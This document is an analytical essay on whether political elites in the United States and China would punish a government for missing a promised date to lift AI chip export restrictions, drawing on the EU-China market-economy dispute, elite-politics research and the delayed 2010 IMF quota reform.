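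Neither the EU nor the US agreed to treat China as a market economy. In May 2016, amid anger over cheap Chinese steel, the European Parliament voted 546 to 28 against recognising it as one. In October 2017 the US Commerce Department again classified China as a non-market economy. The EU changed its law that December so that investigators could disregard domestic prices in any country with "significant distortions", and published a long report on the distortions in China.

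China began WTO proceedings against the EU and the United States on 12 December 2016, the day after the clause expired, but took only the EU case to a panel. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional view that such proceedings make a breach more damaging to a state's reputation, because a tribunal authoritatively and publicly declares that the state has broken its word. The panel in the EU case never published a ruling. China asked it to suspend work in May 2019, after press reports that a confidential draft had gone largely against China, and the panel's authority lapsed in June 2020. No tribunal has therefore publicly found that the EU or the United States broke a promise.

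It is hard to find any damage to the reputations of the EU or the United States. A China-EU summit in June 2017 ended without a planned joint statement on climate change, partly because of the dispute over the expired clause, but the two sides issued one the following year. China signed a trade agreement with the United States in January 2020. That April, while its case against the EU was still suspended, China joined the EU and other WTO members in a new arrangement for hearing appeals. There is little sign that third countries demanded more from the EU or the United States because of the expired clause.

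Washington and Brussels may still have lost some reputation by refusing. President Trump's tariffs from 2018 onwards damaged relations so much that a smaller effect would be invisible. Many governments also thought that China had broken its own WTO commitments, which made them less likely to sympathise with it. They had known for years that Washington and Brussels might refuse, so few were surprised. The terms also gave both a respectable defence, because they did not state which method members must use from 12 December 2016.

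## Whether elites would punish a broken promise

A president who lets the date pass also faces an elite audience, the officials, legislators, party leaders, officers and experts who follow policy closely and whose support a leader needs. They know exactly what the country signed. Many of them remember dates as part of their job, and some have spent their careers persuading other governments to trust American promises. They can hurt a leader between elections by holding up a bill, delaying a nominee or leaking a memo. If they punished a missed date, audience costs could be large even if hardly any voters noticed it.

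The earlier formula counts only voters. To include elites, let *E* be the political price they would make a leader pay for breaking the promise, minus the price they would make the leader pay for keeping it, in points of approval. The leader keeps the promise if

*n* × *a* × *c* + *E* > *p* + *g*.

In the earlier estimate for a promise due after ten years, the voters' penalty was 0.75 points and the reward for keeping the restriction was 1 point, so an *E* of 0.3 would be enough for the promise to be kept. But *E* is negative if the elites who want to keep the restriction are more powerful than those who want to lift it.

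### How elites constrain a president

*War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders 2015) argues that a democratic leader's main audience for foreign policy is often a small group of elites. Most people take their opinions on foreign policy from politicians they trust, so a president who satisfies the important elites can usually avoid public opposition.

These elites often want different things than voters do, and a few of them, such as a senator whose vote decides a bill, have a great deal of power. Legislators can block a president's bills or investigate the administration. Officials can carry out a policy slowly or tell Congress that the policy is failing. Elites often don't need to do any of this, because a president who expects resistance changes the policy in advance.

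Saunders argues that Lyndon Johnson's main political task at home, while escalating the Vietnam War, was to manage elites, even though he had won the 1964 election in a landslide and the public did not know much about Vietnam. Historians have long debated whether Johnson escalated partly to protect the Great Society, domestic reforms that Congress could have held up. If legislators had that much influence over a war, they could presumably make a president lift an export rule.

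A small audience is also easier to win over, because a president can offer personal favours to a few committee chairs but not to every voter. Someone who wanted to keep a chip restriction could offer the promise's defenders in Congress something they wanted more, such as support for another bill. Saunders suggests that elite politics may therefore weaken the credibility democracies are supposed to have.

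Elites also consider their careers. Many Democratic senators had serious doubts about the Iraq War but voted for it because they thought it would help them run for president, as Saunders (2021) recounts in *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy*. A senator could similarly believe that the United States should lift an AI restriction on time but vote to keep it for the same reason. The same review describes a decline in foreign-policy expertise in Congress. Presidents restrain themselves only if they expect somebody to object, and fewer legislators now know enough to do so.

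### Autocrats and their colleagues

Dictators can face audience costs too, according to research that Saunders cites, because many of them depend on colleagues who can remove them. An official who joins a successful plot gains influence under the new leader, but one who moves alone may go to prison, so each will act only if confident that the others will. A leader who controls the secret police can find the plotters before they learn to trust one another, and one who controls appointments can fill the top posts with people who would lose them if the leader fell.

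Nikita Khrushchev had no police force of his own, and his colleagues secured the cooperation of the KGB, the secret police, before they removed him as Soviet leader in 1964. Nearly all of the top officials kept their jobs afterwards. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and put relatives in positions of power.

If foreign governments notice such differences, they should be more willing to resist threats from leaders whom nobody can remove. The table shows the estimated chance that a state responded to a threat or use of force with military action in disputes from 1946 to 1999, after adjusting for military strength and other factors. In a personalist regime, a single leader controls the security forces and access to high office.

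| Government making the threat | Chance that the target resisted |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | 27% |
| Single-party regime | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Among the autocracies in the table, only personalist regimes differ from democracies by a statistically significant amount. The estimates suggest that party leaders can make a dictator's threats as believable as voters make a president's.

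China is formally a single-party regime, and the party's Central Committee could in principle replace Xi Jinping. But Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, and has filled the party's highest body with allies since 2022. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a member of the Politburo and one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. Officials who saw this are unlikely to criticise Xi over a missed date for lifting AI restrictions. In this respect China now looks closer to a personalist regime than to the Soviet Union of 1964. Power could become more collective again before a promise fell due, but a waiting state cannot count on that when it signs.

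It is also unclear whether party leaders would object even if they could do so safely. The evidence comes from military threats, and a Politburo that would despise a leader for backing down before a rival might be happy for him to keep advanced chips from foreigners. Some officials might worry about China's reputation among foreign governments, particularly in the developing countries whose support it seeks, but they could hardly punish Xi and would have to persuade him instead.

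Some political scientists now describe American foreign policy as personalist too. They argue that extreme polarisation has left members of the president's party with little reason to punish him, that Congress gave up important powers after the attacks of September 2001, and that the advisers in Donald Trump's second term are loyalists who no longer restrain him. Another president would have to keep any promise due after January 2029, and might appoint more independent advisers. But polarisation and the growth of presidential power began long before Trump and will probably outlast his presidency.

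### Whether policy elites mind breaking promises

American policy elites seem reluctant to sign promises that their government may break. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, surveyed 95 people who averaged 22 years of work related to trade agreements. They included former members of Congress, senior officials from the Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office, business executives and staff of non-governmental groups.

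All 95 participants read about a trade agreement that would benefit each country more if others joined and complied. Some, chosen at random, read that an independent body promptly punished violators, while the rest read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. The participants said how likely they would be to sign, then answered again after learning that there was a 50% chance that the United States would be unable to meet its obligations and that this could damage its credibility.

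At first, more than six in ten said there was a better than 60% chance they would sign. After the warning, fewer than four in ten said so. The average chance of signing fell by about 15 percentage points. It fell by only about 3 points more when the agreement had an enforcement body, a difference that could easily be random variation. They were apparently worried about something other than formal punishment, such as lost reputation or informal retaliation.

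This is somewhat reassuring for waiting states. If officials tend to oppose signing promises they expect to fail, an American signature is some evidence that the people who negotiated the promise expected to keep it. But the participants were asked whether to sign an agreement, not whether they would punish a president who broke one already in force. Their reluctance to sign was also limited. Even when the chance of default was 50%, the average answer was between 41% and 60%.

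Distance in time probably weakens the reluctance further. Hafner-Burton and colleagues measured patience by offering each participant 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60. The more patient participants reacted more strongly to the risk of default, by roughly 11 percentage points. This comparison was not experimental, so some other trait of patient people may explain the difference, but the result agrees with the theory of repeated games.

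Suppose a state gets a payoff of 1 a year if it stays out of an agreement and 2 a year while the agreement works. In the year it breaks the agreement it gets 3, and after that it gets nothing because nobody cooperates with it. An official values each year's payoff at 0.9 times the previous year's. If the state will break the agreement after one year, joining gains 2.8 in present value through the year of the breach, compared with staying out, but loses 8.1 afterward, so the official refuses to sign. If the breach will come after ten years, the gain is 7.2 and the loss only 3.1, so the same official signs. An official who uses 0.95 instead of 0.9 would refuse even with the ten-year delay, because the gain would be 9.2 and the loss 11.4.

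With these invented payoffs, only a very patient official refuses to sign a ten-year promise that the country is certain to break. In practice, nobody would be certain that the country would break it, and officials could sincerely but wrongly expect their successors to lift the restrictions.

Officials who foresee trouble can also sign a looser commitment. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that governments need commitments flexible enough to honour, and suggest that climate diplomats learned this when they replaced the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets with pledges that each country sets for itself. For an AI sunset, this could mean replacing a date with a vague condition for easing restrictions. American officials would then avoid making a false promise, but the waiting states would have very little to hold them to.

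### How far elites differ from the public

Elites would be a useful substitute for voters if they cared much more about consistency than voters do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the two groups by collecting experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary people. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that, after correcting for the number of tests, the two groups responded differently to only 19 of 162 treatments, or 12%.

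Kertzer also compared elites' and the public's answers to 1,504 matched foreign policy questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. The apparent gap between the two groups narrowed after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences, so part of it reflects who joins the elite rather than what people learn once they get there.

The experimental result may be less informative than it looks. When Guntermann and Lenz removed placebos and non-political cases and combined similar treatments, the share with a significant difference between elites and the public rose to 23%. They also found that most of the treatments had not clearly affected either group, and two groups will look alike if a treatment affects neither. Only 30 treatments had a significant effect on elites, and in 19 of those the public responded differently. So elites may well react to a broken promise in their own way, but this research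 gives no reason to assume that they would react more harshly than voters.

If elites have the same preferences as voters and are only better informed, they resemble the fully attentive public in the earlier table on publicity, with whom the president lost 3 points for breaking the promise and 4 for keeping it. Elites' knowledge of the date therefore helps the waiting states only if elites also object more to a broken promise than to lifting the restrictions.

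Elites may even give a president bad advice about voters. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An adviser who makes this mistake would probably overestimate how many votes the president would lose by lifting a restriction on foreigners, and might recommend waiting until after the next election.

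### Who would want the restrictions lifted

Diplomats are the most natural allies of the waiting states. Career diplomats know the countries where they serve and tend to favour cooperation with them, according to research that Saunders reviews. An American ambassador in Nairobi would often hear about the missed date from Kenyan ministers and report their complaints to Washington. But an ambassador to a small country has little influence over chip policy, and one who argued for selling chips to China might seem to have taken China's side.

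Security officials would mostly want to keep the restrictions. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States should maintain as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips, and no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead. The following month, the government announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China. Sullivan's goal has no obvious end date. Officials would also risk more blame for lifting restrictions than for keeping them. If somebody used exported chips in an attack, Congress would want to know who had approved the sale, but it probably wouldn't hold a hearing on who had made Kenya wait another year.

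Legislators have the strongest means of punishing a president, and their recent conduct suggests they would use them against one who lifted restrictions on a rival. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow NVIDIA to sell its H200 chips to China. The next month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, with large majorities in both parties, a bill that would let Congress block such sales. Legislators might object less to sales to friendly countries, although they could worry that China would get the chips from there. Chip companies would lobby to regain their lost sales, and might be the most effective supporters of the states waiting for restrictions to be lifted.

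The people who build AI have special influence because few politicians can judge its dangers for themselves. Saunders explains that less informed elites look to better-informed ones for guidance and learn most from surprising statements, such as criticism of a president by a member of the same party. A warning from an AI company's own staff is similarly surprising because they generally stand to gain when the company sells its products.

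Many of them now have doubts that could lead to such warnings. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Experts who would not trust these models with American customers would be unlikely to criticise a president for withholding them from foreign customers. They might testify that the delay was wise, and Levy and colleagues found that new information with expert support removed most of the penalty for a broken commitment.

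These doubts concern the companies' most powerful models and apply less to a promise to let a foreign university buy ordinary AI chips, which some of the same employees might support. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 for stronger controls on chip exports to China. Many AI researchers at universities value open science and work with foreign colleagues, so they may be more sympathetic to the waiting states, but they have few ways to punish a president.

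*E* could therefore be positive for a promise to a friendly, poor country, if diplomats and companies pressed for the promise to be kept and nobody powerful objected. It is probably negative for a promise to China. Elites would also split differently over restrictions on the strongest models than over restrictions on chips, since even people who dislike export controls may fear the models.

### The IMF reform that waited for Congress

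In 2010 the United States agreed to give emerging economies more weight in the International Monetary Fund. Although much of the American foreign-policy elite wanted to keep this promise, the country kept it more than three years late.

Each IMF member's quota determines how much money it contributes and, largely, how many votes it has. Under the 2010 agreement, members would double total quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing countries. China's quota would rise from sixth-largest to third-largest. Members aimed to complete the reform by their annual meeting in October 2012.

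The package needed the approval of members with 85% of the votes. The United States had almost 17%, which gave it a veto that it would keep under the new system. It did not have to increase its total commitment to the IMF, because it could move about $63 billion from an existing credit line into its quota. But Congress had to approve the change.

President Barack Obama's administration had helped to negotiate the deal, but it did not ask Congress to act until 2013, after both the target date and Obama's re-election. The Treasury then pressed hard for the reform, Christine Lagarde, the head of the IMF, repeatedly appealed to Congress, and former Treasury secretaries from both parties supported it. These are the sort of people who remember a deadline and care whether the country keeps its promises.

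House Republicans blocked the IMF reform. Some disliked IMF bailouts or feared that it would put American money and influence at risk. John Taylor, an economist and former Treasury official, supported them, objecting that the IMF had bent its lending rules to rescue Greece in 2010. Others saw a chance to bargain. When the Senate's Democratic leaders tried to pass the reform as part of a Ukraine aid bill in March 2014, House Republicans wanted a delay to unrelated tax rules for politically active non-profit groups in exchange. The administration refused, and the Democrats dropped the reform so that Ukraine could get the aid.

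Congress finally approved the reform in December 2015, as part of a large spending bill. In return, Republicans obtained several conditions, including that the United States try to end the exception the IMF had used for Greece. The reform took effect in January 2016.

The delay annoyed many governments. In April 2014 the G20 finance ministers said they were deeply disappointed. That July Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa complained about it at the summit where they agreed to found their own development bank. China also launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain, Germany and other US allies joined in 2015 despite American objections. The treasury secretary, Jack Lew, told Congress that March that the delay was threatening American credibility and influence. China might well have founded the bank anyway, since it had money to lend and wanted more influence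 in Asia, but the delay gave it a good argument for doing so.

Voters played almost no part. The Republicans held the House in 2012 and enlarged their majority in 2014, and there is little sign that anybody lost a seat over the IMF. Elites did not punish the legislators who blocked the reform either. The experts who wanted it could write letters and testify, but they had no leverage over a Republican whose voters and colleagues were content. Saunders's point about concentrated power explains the result better than the balance of expert opinion does. A few people in the House had a veto, and for more than two years the Treasury would not or could not give them what they wanted.

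In some ways this was an easier promise to keep than an AI sunset. Few Americans feared IMF quotas, the money was already committed, and the president who had made the promise was still in office and wanted to honour it. An AI sunset may be easier in one respect, because a president can often lift export controls without Congress. Opponents would have to pass a law to stop it, probably over a veto, whereas the House Republicans could block the IMF promise by not acting. But that helps the waiting states only if the president in office on the due date wants to lift the restrictions.
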